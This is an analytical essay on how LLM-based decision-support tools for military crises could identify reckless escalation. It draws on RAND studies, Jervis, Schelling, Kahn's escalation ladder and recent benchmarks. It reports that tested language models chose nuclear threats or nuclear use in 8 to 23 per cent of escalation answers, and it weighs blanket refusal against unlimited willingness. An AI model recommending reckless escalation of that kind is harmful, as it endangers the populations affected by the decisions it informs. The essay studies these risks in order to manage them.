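# Defining reckless escalation for AI decision support in crises

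## Crisis decision support and the basic terms of escalation

In military and diplomatic work, decision support is software that gives officials assessments, forecasts or ranked options but does not itself order action. Governments have begun to build it on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models can draft a recommendation to use force as easily as a memo. This raises a question for deterrence theory, the study of how threats prevent attacks, about which recommendations in a crisis are dangerous enough that the software should attach a warning to them or withhold them.

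Suppose a missile battery destroys a patrol aircraft over disputed water, and a staff officer gives a model the first reports and asks it to list and rank the possible responses. The model's output can affect the decision at four points. The first is its account of what happened. The reports may fit either an order from the other side's capital or a battery commander's misreading of a radar track, and a summary that settles on one explanation biases everything after it. The second is its forecast of how the adversary would reply to each response. The third is the list of options. If the list runs from a diplomatic protest to a strike on the battery but omits a call to the opposing commander, the officer may never think of the call. The fourth is the ranking, which is the most visible and probably the easiest to overrule, since the officer can see the whole list and disagree with its order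 but can't see from the output that an option is missing or an assessment is skewed.

### How far the practice has gone

Most of the detailed public evidence is American. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial language models, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini there at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The military version of ChatGPT handles controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret (Oliverio, 2026, *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*). A live plan to strike another state would be far more restricted. The user count is therefore weak evidence about crisis advice, and most of those users are presumably doing office work.

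Planning tools come closer to the officer's request. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that the Pentagon is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and back-office tasks, and has already used it to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran. They write that nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" for now, though some work continues, including on the cybersecurity of nuclear command networks. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, covers a further step, software agents that produce new target options faster than any human staff could. Contractors are also selling planning tools. On a sponsored page titled *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, Scale AI promotes planning agents by citing a project at the US commands for the Pacific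 and Europe, though the 36 per cent figure is the company's own.

These tools fit into the Pentagon's strategy for joint command and control. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain that the strategy has three pillars, called "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI is used mainly in the second, where it sorts and analyses incoming information to speed up a commander's decision. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and communications into joint command and control.

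Other governments disclose less, but their stated aims are similar. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, reproduces a comparison by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network in which the United States, China and Russia all emphasise AI's role in supporting command decisions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, cites a State Department AI strategy of September 2025 as a sign that language models are entering diplomatic work too. A strategy document shows intent, so it is much weaker evidence than the reports from Iran.

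### What the human-control pledges cover

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues list the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan, but not Israel or North Korea.

The promises differ in scope, as their wording in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* shows. China's joint statement with the United States in November 2024 concerns "the decision to use nuclear weapons". India's foreign secretary said in Geneva in February 2026 that nuclear decisions will remain under human control, a statement also reported by the public broadcaster, News On AIR (2026). Pakistan supports the principle and urges the other nuclear-armed states to endorse it. Russia told the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation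 Treaty that human involvement and judgement play a decisive role in the nuclear field. The United States, Britain and France went further in 2022, promising human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, and the United States repeated much of that language in May 2026.

None of these pledges prevents a model from giving advice. The shorter ones cover only the decision itself, not the assessments or ranked lists that inform it. Wording that includes "informing" also covers the preparation of advice, but it only requires that a human take part. An officer who reads the model's ranking and passes it to a superior meets that requirement. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human "in the loop" calls for an operator to select and authorise specific targets, and someone who picks from a machine-generated list does both.

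Timing is also a problem. The destruction of the patrol aircraft is not a nuclear matter, so the nuclear pledges do not apply to the first or second response. By the time anyone considers nuclear use, several rounds of advice on conventional responses may have narrowed the choices. American policy is looser for those earlier rounds. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) points out that the United States affirms human control in nuclear decision-making but refers to "human judgement" over the use of force with conventional weapons.

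A newer understanding between Washington and Beijing appears broader. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Being "involved" is also a weaker requirement than being "in control", and the officer with the ranked list would meet it.

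Governments have been slow to define these terms more precisely. The Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI tools in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice. SIPRI (2025) found limited clarity about national positions and about what "human control" means. Russia opposes writing phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that they lack a clear legal definition. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly passed resolution 80/23, on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. The votes do not reveal each government's reasons, but they suggest that the nuclear powers would prefer to state the principle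 themselves and not let other states define its terms.

Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient because AI advice can still influence human decisions. Commanders under pressure may receive menus of options from an algorithm with less time to judge them, and people under stress are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over their own. The developer Scale AI, in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), opposes letting AI make nuclear decisions but also accepts that it may shape the analysis that reaches human decision-makers.

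### The vocabulary of escalation

Most of the terms for judging such advice date from the Cold War. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a monograph from the American research organisation RAND, states them clearly. Forrest Morgan and four colleagues wrote it for the US Air Force, which commissioned it after a 2004 war game, well before language models existed, in which escalation ran out of control and surprised both the human players and the controllers.

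Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. A threshold is a line between kinds of act, and a participant sees crossing it as a qualitative change in the conflict. More violence is therefore not always escalation. If two armies already shell each other across a border, a heavier barrage on the same trenches may not be escalation, but the first air raid on a city would be.

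Vertical escalation raises the intensity of a conflict, for example through new weapons or new kinds of target, while horizontal escalation widens its geography. In the early 1980s, the Reagan administration considered responding to a Soviet-led attack on Western Europe horizontally, by striking the Soviets or their allies in Cuba or the Far East, rather than vertically, by using nuclear weapons in Europe. The idea failed over concern that Moscow might accept losses at the periphery in exchange for victory over NATO. Many acts escalate a conflict in both ways. RAND gives the example of bombing that moves gradually closer to an enemy capital, and therefore treats the two as dimensions of one space.

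A second set of terms concerns how escalation comes about:

- *Deliberate* escalation is intended. Germany introduced poison gas in the First World War in the hope of breaking the deadlock in the trenches.
- *Inadvertent* escalation follows from an intended act whose meaning to the adversary was not foreseen. In 1950 United Nations forces drove into North Korea after their side had raised, and dismissed, the possibility that China would intervene. China sent in its army, and the war went on for more than two further years.
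- *Accidental* escalation follows from an error or an unauthorised act. On 24 August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake. Britain raided Berlin the next night, which contributed to the German decision to bomb British cities.

Each kind of escalation calls for different decision support. An official who means to escalate needs an estimate of whether the gain is worth the risk. An official who might escalate inadvertently needs to know that the adversary will see the act as worse than intended, and this is where a well-placed warning could do the most good. Accidents depend mostly on training, equipment and rules of engagement, which ranking options cannot fix, though a model can flag an option that puts nervous crews close together. Real crises mix these kinds of escalation. For example, the battery may have fired in error, but the reply to it will be deliberate.

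Deterrence means convincing an adversary that an act would leave it worse off than holding back. The usual tools are a threat of punishment and a visible ability to make the act fail, which theorists call denial. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Washington threatened to punish Iraq if it used chemical weapons, which also let Saddam Hussein know where one threshold lay. RAND adds that the adversary must believe its own restraint will be met with restraint. An adversary has no reason to hold back if the threat will be carried out whatever it does.

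The nuclear terms "first use", "first strike" and "second strike" sound alike but mean different things. First use is being the first to use a nuclear weapon at all, as the United States did at Hiroshima. A first strike is an attack launched first to destroy the other side's nuclear forces, such as an opening salvo against its missile silos and bomber bases. Hiroshima was not a first strike, because Japan had no nuclear forces. A second strike is nuclear retaliation after a first strike, for instance by a submarine that was at sea when the silos were hit. Fujimoto and Benz describe how first use became more important in nuclear policy as the American lead over the Soviet Union narrowed, and how states then worked to secure a second strike so that no attacker could expect to escape retaliation. China's no-first-use policy allows it to prepare a second strike, but a model that confuses the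 terms could report such preparations as a plan to attack.

### Answering, flagging and declining

A model can respond to the officer's request in three ways. It can answer by producing the ranked list. It can flag, which means attaching a specific warning to the list, such as that the radar beside the battery may also be part of the adversary's early warning against nuclear attack. Or it can decline, which means withholding a requested recommendation and telling the officer so. A model can decline only part of a request, for example by ranking four responses and refusing to recommend a fifth.

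If the model drops the fifth option without saying so, the officer cannot tell whether the omission was deliberate or an oversight. Jensen and colleagues made a similar distinction when scoring their tests. They counted an explicit refusal on safety or ethical grounds as a refusal, and a response with neither a valid answer nor a stated refusal as a failure. Refusals were very rare. GLM-4.7, the model with the most refusals and failures combined, refused in 5 of its 47,570 responses. The tests asked for one choice and a short rationale, so they do not measure how often a model would have flagged an option if free to do so.

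Flagging has a precedent in ordinary military staff work. According to RAND, air commanders and their staffs have a duty to tell senior commanders and policymakers the escalation risks of each course of action and to suggest how to manage them.

If the model refused any discussion of force, it could not give the warnings that come out of that discussion. Working out what an adversary would treat as intolerable, or whether one's own threat would deter or provoke, requires talking through strikes, blockades and threats in some detail. A refusal leaves the officer with the same decision, the same deadline and less information. The officer can also ask other models, since GenAI.mil alone offers several. A blanket refusal would also treat an armed escort for the next patrol flight the same way as a nuclear threat.

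Unlimited willingness fails for a different reason. The officer asked for the best response, and a model that ranks options by military effect will tend to favour whichever destroys the most capability soonest. RAND warns planners against such plans, which gain a tactical advantage but risk great strategic harm. The advance into North Korea was going well militarily until China entered the war. Planners also cannot count on models to show restraint unprompted, since those in the benchmark chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of their escalation answers.

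Escalation alone also cannot be the trigger for a warning or a refusal, because states sometimes escalate for defensible reasons and deterrence depends on their being able to. The narrower category is reckless escalation, which knowingly or avoidably runs a grave risk that the stakes do not justify or that a safer option would avoid. A strike on the battery that shot down the aircraft could be reckless or not, depending on what else its radar is used to monitor and how the other government would interpret the attack.

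## Why escalation depends on what the adversary perceives

The staff officer cannot tell from the strike alone whether attacking the missile battery would be escalation, because RAND's definition depends on whether at least one participant considers the threshold significant. RAND's word is "believes", which *Understanding Escalation* (Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues, 2025), a later RAND study for the US Army, takes to mean "perceives".

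The amount of destruction is a poor guide to where thresholds lie. According to RAND, the firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 did far more damage than any later air raid, including Hiroshima, yet American and Japanese leaders both saw Hiroshima as the start of a new phase of the war. The American campaign against Japanese shipping grew from almost nothing until it wrecked Japan's economy, but no single sinking changed the terms of the conflict. RAND concludes that thresholds exist "in the minds of the actors rather than in objective reality".

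The definition does not include intent, which determines whether an escalation was deliberate, inadvertent or accidental, but not whether one took place. If the attacker thinks a strike is routine and the target thinks it opens a new kind of war, the conflict has escalated, because the target will respond to what it thinks has happened. Mazarr and colleagues write that an opponent who sees a threshold crossed will more likely than not presume that the other side meant to cross it, especially in a war or an intense crisis. It is therefore a mistake for a model to pass an option because the official means it as a limited response, since whether it escalates the conflict depends on how the adversary sees it.

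An act can also count as escalation because the attacker sees it that way. When the United States stepped up its bombing of North Vietnam in the 1960s, it mainly wanted to warn Hanoi about future harm. Mazarr and colleagues describe the campaign as a largely failed attempt to look escalatory, but it still counts as escalation because Washington thought it was crossing a line. This half of the test is fairly easy for decision support, and much easier than the adversary's half, because officials can tell the software which of their own acts they regard as serious steps.

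### The cruise missiles in Bosnia

In 1995, while NATO was bombing the Bosnian Serb Army, the US Navy fired Tomahawk cruise missiles at an air-defence target in western Bosnia, the first use of cruise missiles in that conflict. According to RAND, NATO's air planners chose them purely because they suited the mission, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders interpreted them as a major escalation. The Serbs also saw a deliberate escalation when NATO extended its attacks on air defences from the east of the country to the west, though NATO had done this as a matter of course once it had enough aircraft.

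Allies also disagreed about what counted as escalation. Italy refused to host American F-117 stealth fighters during the campaign because it considered their deployment highly escalatory. This baffled US commanders, who saw little political difference between dropping a 2,000-pound bomb from an F-117 and dropping it from an F-16.

A model that scored the Tomahawk strike by target, warhead and expected casualties would probably have rated it level with the earlier bombing raids. The strike stood out because it was novel, and software can check for novelty by using a log of the fighting to flag any option that would introduce a weapon, region or class of target new to the conflict. RAND has since suggested that Army staff officers ask a related question, whether both sides understand the strategic meaning of a new capability in the same way. The novelty check would produce many false alarms,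 since most new equipment enters a war without anyone treating it as a turning point. But it is easy to run and would have flagged both the missiles and the move west.

The harder problem is that the adversary may not have a threshold yet. RAND argues that in many cases an adversary's leaders have not formed an attitude toward an act and will decide what it means only after it happens. In RAND's best example, US analysts who had thought about escalation for decades could not say with certainty how their own government would react to an attack on its satellites, and its leaders could not know either. Thresholds also shift. A government that would tolerate a change of weapons while holding its own may find it intolerable once it is losing.

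Better intelligence can reveal a red line that the adversary's leaders have privately agreed on, but not a decision they haven't made. If an act has no precedent, the model has to forecast how a group of people under stress will decide, so a confident answer should arouse suspicion.

### How a defensive act comes to look offensive

The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, traced misreadings like the one in Bosnia to the lack of any authority above states. Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe, even when neither side bears the other ill will. This is called the security dilemma. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy able to do that could also raid any coast, cut off any trade and isolate any colony. Germans knew that their own colonies and commerce were vulnerable to it,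 which the British often overlooked when they complained about the German fleet.

Jervis identifies two linked failures of empathy that make the dilemma worse. A government doesn't see that its own arms frighten others, and it doesn't see that others may be arming out of fear. The reasoning that links these failures seems sound to the government itself. It knows its arms are defensive and assumes the other side knows this too, so it concludes that the other side has no honest reason to object and must be planning aggression if it does. Secretary of State Dean Acheson reasoned this way in 1949 when he told the Senate that any nation claiming the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth".

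The officer's own options could prompt the same reasoning. An armed escort would protect the crew of the next patrol flight, but the battery's commander may see fighters approaching the radar as the start of an attack. If the battery switches its radar to tracking mode in response, the escort's pilots may take that as proof of hostile intent.

Governments rarely correct for this. Jervis observes in *Deterrence and Perception* that leaders know how hard it is to read others but generally believe their own intentions are clear. In 1950 American leaders had no plan to threaten China from a conquered North Korea and thought everyone could see that, so they did not realise that Chinese leaders feared exactly this. Chinese leaders made a similar mistake. Their signals that they would enter the war were too subtle, and RAND notes that they did not realise the Americans had missed them.

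Jervis thought every policy paper should contain a section on how each option would look to the audiences that matter. Governments seldom wrote one, partly because it takes a lot of work. A language model could draft this section for every option in seconds. This may be the most useful thing such a system could do in a crisis, provided the draft reflects the adversary's actual beliefs rather than those of a generic foreign government.

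A model that always attributes hostility to fear would make the opposite mistake. Jervis warns that people alert to the security dilemma are more likely to treat an aggressor as an insecure defender of the status quo. British leaders made this mistake with Hitler, partly because of their beliefs about what caused the First World War. The estimate therefore has to allow for an adversary that understands that an act is defensive and objects because the defence would hinder its plans.

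### What the software would have to estimate

Escalation depends on how likely the adversary is to conclude, from the information it has, that a threshold has been crossed. The officer knows the target list and the order to turn back after one pass, but the adversary's leaders know only what their radars show and their commanders report, and some of that may be false.

One way to build the estimate is to list the meanings the adversary might give the act and consider each in turn. Take the strike on the battery, with numbers invented for the purpose. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the other government sees a limited reprisal and a 30 per cent chance that it sees the opening of a wider air campaign. Suppose also that it would consider a threshold crossed with probability 0.2 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. The total is then:

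(0.7 × 0.2) + (0.3 × 0.9) = 0.41

Now suppose that a call to the opposing commander, made as the strike ends, cuts the chance of the second interpretation to 10 per cent. The total becomes:

(0.9 × 0.2) + (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.27

The strike is the same in both cases. The calculation is mainly useful for identifying which interpretation accounts for most of the danger and what might make that interpretation less likely.

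Mazarr and colleagues say escalation risk cannot be reduced to a single number, so they would resist treating either figure as a measure of it. Their tool is a set of 15 questions intended to support judgement, not to predict. The probability here is narrower than the risk they mean, because it leaves out how the adversary would respond and how much harm would follow. Even so, its second decimal place is meaningless. A rough range and a sentence on the interpretation behind it would serve an officer better.

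Several kinds of evidence could inform that range. RAND finds that the easiest thresholds to anticipate are those a state set out in policy before the crisis, such as Beijing's sensitivity to a Taiwanese declaration of independence. Chinese and Russian writings on escalation also differ from American ones. The course of the conflict matters as well. Drawing on theory and past cases, Mazarr and colleagues list acts that tend to look escalatory, including hitting targets that had been off limits, putting the opponent on course for a worse defeat than it had feared, and refusing to compromise after the opponent has made what it regards as a conciliatory move. A model could check an option against such a list, but the check would rest on guesses about what the opponent expects and how it sees its own conduct.

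Statistics from past crises can supply a starting point. *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* (Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues, 2024) analysed 300 crises between 1963 and 2019. It compared violent and non-violent moves at three stages: the act that set off the crisis, the defender's response and the challenger's reply. States were more likely to answer in kind when the stakes were low. The study also cites earlier research suggesting that the opening stage is the most volatile, because the two sides often do not yet know each other's red lines. But these data record what states did, so they do not show when a government saw a threshold crossed and held back. The split between violent and non-violent acts also could not have distinguished a Tomahawk from a bomb. Mazarr and colleagues caution that knowing what average states usually do gives no firm basis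 for predicting one confrontation.

Checking the model's estimates afterwards is harder still. *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) explains that it is often difficult to establish what a leader perceived, because the records mix real beliefs with those the leader wanted others to hold. Some leaders form a view only after acting, to fit what they have done. If a model gives a 90 per cent chance that the adversary will see escalation and the adversary does not, the estimate may still have been sound, and checking it would require a large number of similar cases. Historians' accounts can also change. Scholars long assumed that China entered the Korean War because UN forces were nearing the Yalu River on its border. RAND cites later work, based on Chinese records, that puts the threshold at the 38th parallel, far to the south, so a model trained on the older histories would have learned the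 wrong threshold.

### Whether declaring a red line gives the adversary a veto

A standard based on perception seems open to abuse. If escalation is whatever the adversary considers significant, the adversary can make the software warn against patrol flights, sanctions or a critical speech just by announcing that these would cross a red line. RAND points out that states try to create or reinforce thresholds to deter others from crossing them, and a government that learned its rival relied on such software would have one more reason to do so.

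The thresholds an adversary announces can differ from the ones it believes in. The definition concerns what the adversary believes, and an announcement is only evidence of that. Some declared red lines are bluffs, and adversaries leave some real ones undeclared because naming them would expose a weakness. During the Cold War, an American scholar could warn that a conventional war in Europe might leave Soviet nuclear forces open to a first strike, but RAND observes that it would have been unthinkable for Soviet leaders to say so themselves. A model that counted only declared red lines would be too cautious about bluffs and would miss the undeclared lines.

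The distinction is less clear than this suggests, because announcing a line can help commit a government to enforcing it. Beardsley and colleagues describe how governments "tie hands" by making threats that will lose them support if they don't follow through. A leader who began by bluffing may later find it too damaging to back down. Public declarations should therefore raise the estimate somewhat, and more so when the speaker would lose support at home or among allies by backing down.

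A state's past behaviour helps observers separate bluffs from real red lines, though less than one might expect. Jervis distinguishes a state's reputation for doing what it says from its record of standing firm or retreating, whatever it said. Observers who rely only on the record learn little from a new declaration. The record is most informative when the new situation closely resembles an old one, and it is unclear how much observers can learn from it about a very different situation.

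A past retreat can even make a state more willing to use force. After leaving Indochina in 1975, the United States was eager to use force to free the *Mayaguez*, a seized American ship, because it had just retreated and wanted to show that it would still defend its other interests. Jervis compares this to a poker player caught bluffing, whom the others may expect either to bluff again or to stop bluffing. He did not think scholars knew enough to say when each expectation is right. A model that lowered its estimate of escalation risk every time an adversary let a red line be crossed could be most confident of the adversary's restraint just before the adversary decided to resist.

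Too much caution is also harmful, and it can arise without the adversary declaring anything. In the 1930s the British put remarkably little effort into calculating the damage each ton of German bombs would do, and they overestimated it by a factor of 25. They also misjudged the German air force, which was built mainly to support ground troops. Jervis calls the resulting caution self-deterrence. Software that treated every conceivable objection as a likely threshold could produce the same effect on a larger scale.

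RAND advises leaders to identify the adversary's likely thresholds and then either respect them or cross them deliberately, if they judge that they can tolerate the escalation. Suppose the other government had declared that any military flight within 50 kilometres of the battery was an act of war, but had only protested after twenty earlier flights. The shooting may mean that the government now enforces its declaration, or only that a commander misread a radar track, and its earlier reactions are not enough to tell which. The software can show the declaration, the earlier reactions and whatever has changed since the last flight next to the option for an armed escort, so that anyone who approves the escort knows which line it may cross.

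## Escalation ladders and how a rung becomes a threshold

Software can show an official which line an armed escort may cross only if someone has given it a list of lines. The usual starting point is an escalation ladder, a list of acts ordered from mild to extreme, with each step called a rung. The American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn published the best-known ladder in his 1965 book *On Escalation*. It has 44 rungs in seven groups, with a threshold between each group and the next. *Concepts and Models of Escalation* (Davis and Stan, 1984) reproduces the full ladder.

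| Rungs | Group | Examples | Threshold below the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Subcrisis manoeuvring | Diplomatic gestures, solemn declarations | None |
| 4–9 | Traditional crises | Show of force, mobilisation, harassing acts of violence | Don't rock the boat |
| 10–20 | Intense crises | Breaking off relations, large conventional war, nuclear ultimatums | Nuclear war is unthinkable |
| 21–25 | Bizarre crises | Local nuclear war, evacuation of about 70 per cent of the population | No nuclear use |
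| 26–31 | Exemplary central attacks | Demonstration attack on the enemy's homeland, reciprocal reprisals | Central sanctuary |
| 32–38 | Military central wars | Declaration of general war, attacks on the enemy's forces | Central war |
| 39–44 | Civilian central wars | Destroying cities one at a time, spasm war | City targeting |

The ladder's bottom rung is an "ostensible crisis", which a Harvard Crimson review (1965) described as one in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously. The top rung is a spasm war, in which a state fires its whole arsenal. More than half of the rungs involve some use of nuclear weapons.

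Kahn thought the rungs of the ladder could be taken out of order. In passages collected by the Hudson Institute, he called the ladder a convenient list of options and wrote that none of the paths from a minor crisis to all-out war was inevitable. He also compared it to a department store with seven floors, where a leader gets off the lift at one floor and chooses among the goods there.

The order within a floor can look odd, as when Kahn put a worldwide embargo at rung 20, five rungs above "barely nuclear war". Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder* reproduces his rung descriptions, in which barely nuclear war means that a nuclear weapon goes off by accident, or that one side uses it and pretends it was an accident. Kahn supposed that the other side would accept this as an accident or a limited episode, so he placed the rung below the no-nuclear-use threshold. That threshold,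 his most important, therefore depends on whether the use looks deliberate, and a program that only checked for a nuclear explosion would put it somewhere else.

### Escalation dominance

Strategists also used the ladder to describe military advantage. A state with escalation dominance can win at any rung the conflict might reach, and RAND adds that ideally it could also choose the rung at which the dispute is settled. More often a state dominates only part of the ladder, which gives its opponent a reason to avoid that part. In his last book, Kahn set a standard that depended on the opponent's choices as well as on forces, requiring that Soviet leaders always prefer conciliation to further escalation.

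A model that compared only the two sides' forces might recommend climbing to wherever its own side is stronger, without accounting for the opponent's ability to change the ladder. *Reconstructing the Ladder*, by Lo, Ng and Lo, describes how India and Pakistan have each changed the ladder the other faces. After Pakistan-linked terrorists attacked India's parliament in 2001, the Indian army mobilised too slowly to retaliate before Pakistan had mobilised too. India then developed a doctrine called Cold Start, for quick strikes small enough to deny Pakistan a justification for escalating. In 2011 Pakistan tested a short-range nuclear missile, the Nasr, which many observers took as an attempt to create a nuclear rung low enough to deter those strikes. An estimate of escalation dominance made before the test would have been out of date afterwards.

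### Why some lines hold

Most of Kahn's rungs are not thresholds. A government can go from a show of force at rung 5 to mobilisation at rung 6 without anyone concluding that the conflict has changed in kind. In an appendix to *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained what makes some steps thresholds.

Schelling (1980) argued that enemies who want to keep a war limited can seldom negotiate the limits openly, so each has to guess which line the other will also recognise. The best candidates are simple, differ in kind from whatever lies beyond them and have few rivals. The land a hundred miles north of the Soviet border with Iran was much like the land a hundred miles south of it, but the border was the obvious place to stop because nobody could point to another line that both sides would expect to hold. If Soviet leaders had let Western troops cross it without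 a dramatic response, they would have conceded that their territory was open to a gradually expanding war. Schelling accepted that the physical difference between artillery and small, accurate nuclear weapons was fading, but he thought that people who called these weapons just another kind of artillery overlooked how limits in war arise.

Schelling suggested a test in which people sit apart and each write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons, by size, target, rate of use or anything else. They win a prize only if all their answers match. He predicted that anyone who proposed a complicated limit would match few others or none. Nuclear weapons come in an almost continuous range of sizes, so any particular size cap looks arbitrary, whereas "no use at all" is easy to guess. He did not claim that the exercise proved which limits would hold in a real war.

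The same reasoning explains why Hiroshima crossed a threshold. A ladder sorted by deaths would not show this, because it would rank the firebombing of Tokyo higher. RAND also counts the Tokyo raid as a profound escalation because it began devastating fire attacks on whole urban areas, so in both cases the kind of attack changed.

States can also create a threshold through habit. In four conflicts between 1950 and 1979, China committed large ground forces but kept its air force back or used it under tight restrictions. Lo and colleagues argue that this added a rung to China's escalation ladder, because China could credibly threaten to bring in its aircraft. They also think weakness in the air force may explain some of the restraint, so a state can create a threshold without planning to.

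A line that rests on expectations weakens when someone crosses it. Schelling thought the main inhibition on nuclear weapons in limited war might disappear with their first use. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), he was unsure whether to call six decades without nuclear use an achievement or good fortune. Kahn thought that after two or three uses the threshold would no longer be a strong barrier, and that people can rarely restore such a custom once it has broken. Crossing the line would therefore make later crises more dangerous, and a model asked only to rank responses to the present crisis could easily leave out that danger.

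### A ladder for a computer

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) adapted Kahn's ladder for a simulation in which language models played the leaders of two nuclear powers. The adapted ladder has 30 options, each with a name, a short description and a number. Eight are concessions with negative values, down to −95 for complete surrender. At zero, all forces return to their pre-crisis positions. Eleven diplomatic, economic and conventional military options run from 3, for formal protests, to 100, for all-out conventional war. The options above these include nuclear signalling at 125, which means announcing that nuclear weapons are "under consideration", a tactical nuclear strike at 450, a threat to destroy major cities at 850 and strategic nuclear war at 1000.

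The models received the descriptions but not the numbers, so they could not simply optimise a score. The program used the numbers to calculate who gained ground and how many forces each side lost. A decision-support system could divide the work in the same way, with a language model drafting options in words and a separate program looking up their values and applying the rules.

The ladder scores threats and actions on the same scale, and a threat against cities scores higher than an actual tactical strike. Payne handles this with what he calls gating. Until one side has used a nuclear weapon, the program counts both the threat (850) and the "final nuclear warning" (950) as only 350 when it calculates territory. This keeps actual nuclear use, at 450, as the firebreak. A rule that flagged "anything above 450" as nuclear use would need a similar correction.

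### Three rules a machine could apply

A program could use such a ladder to test each move that its own side is considering. Here are three possible rules, with limits invented for the example:

- *Fixed line:* flag any move with a value of 125 or more.
- *Jump limit:* flag a move that is more than 25 points above the last exchange, measured by the higher of the two sides' latest moves.
- *Climb limit:* flag a move if the side's upward steps, including this one, add up to more than 50 points. The count restarts once an official has reviewed the warning, because otherwise every later step up would trigger it again.

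Suppose the dispute over the water has so far led both governments to recall their ambassadors, which scores 10. The officer's side then sends reconnaissance flights, and the battery shoots one down. No option on the ladder describes this, but the closest is "limited air strikes", which scores 60. The conflict then grows.

| Proposed move | Value | Last exchange | Jump | Climb | Flagged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
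| Reconnaissance flights | 50 | 10 | 40 | 40 | Jump limit |
| Air strike on the battery | 60 | 60 | 0 | 50 | None |
| Full-scale assault | 80 | 60 | 20 | 70 | Climb limit |
| All-out conventional war | 100 | 90 | 10 | 20 | None |
| Nuclear signalling | 125 | 100 | 25 | 45 | Fixed line |

The fixed line flags nothing before the nuclear announcement, not even all-out conventional war. The jump limit flags the flights, because nothing worse than a recalled ambassador had preceded them. It misses the gradual climb that follows and the nuclear announcement, which is only 25 points above all-out conventional war. The climb limit flags the assault, where moderate steps have added up to a large one. It misses the flights, and it misses the nuclear announcement because the count has restarted.

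The jump limit also treats matching the adversary as safe, but that is only sometimes right. After Germany introduced gas in the First World War, neither side saw Allied gas attacks as much of a further escalation. But RAND notes that many people, including Americans, considered major American operations in Laos and Cambodia a significant escalation, even though North Vietnamese forces had already used both countries extensively. The flaw is worse with nuclear weapons, because a nuclear strike in reply to an equal one would count as a jump of zero.

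The climb limit is the only one of these rules designed for salami tactics, in which a state gets past a limit in steps too small to provoke a response. The website Athenarium illustrates them with a child who is told not to go in the water and starts testing the rule from the bank. In *Stretching and Exploiting Thresholds for High-Order War*, Connable, Campbell and Madden (2016) describe how China used diplomacy, economic pressure and limited military demonstrations to expand its influence in the East and South China Seas. They blame the weak American response partly on strategists who relied on linear models with fixed thresholds. The climb limit's running total would also have registered the gradual American campaign against Japanese shipping.

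None of the rules flags the air strike or the all-out conventional war. Adding more fixed thresholds would flag the war, and Kahn's six thresholds are a precedent for having several. The air strike is harder to flag because its danger depends on what else the battery's radar does, which a rung labelled "limited air strikes" doesn't specify.

### Which criticisms the rules can absorb

The numbers look more precise than they are, because a ladder puts its rungs in order but nobody has measured the distance between them. If the value for nuclear signalling had been 130 instead of 125, the jump limit would have flagged it. Event scales, which assign numbers to recorded acts between states, have the same problem. Counting rungs instead of points doesn't solve it, because the count depends on how finely the author divided the ladder. Kahn's own 1962 version had only 16 rungs. The fixed line is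 the most robust rule here because it needs only the order. Even the order is open to dispute, and Davis and Stan object that a ladder forces its users to rank acts when a neutral description would sometimes be better.

The two sides may also have different ladders. Kahn admitted in 1962 that he had attributed to the Soviets military behaviour that might suit only Americans. Davis and Stan judged that Soviet planners did not see chemical weapons as escalatory in the way they saw nuclear ones. In the Himalayas, according to Lo and colleagues, China and India both treat building supply routes and acclimatising troops to high altitude as escalation, but neither step appears on Kahn's ladder. Software can partly address this problem by keeping a separate ladder for each adversary, testing every option on both sides' ladders and reporting the stronger warning. This approach depends on how well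 the adversary's ladder is known, and some of its rungs may form only during a crisis.

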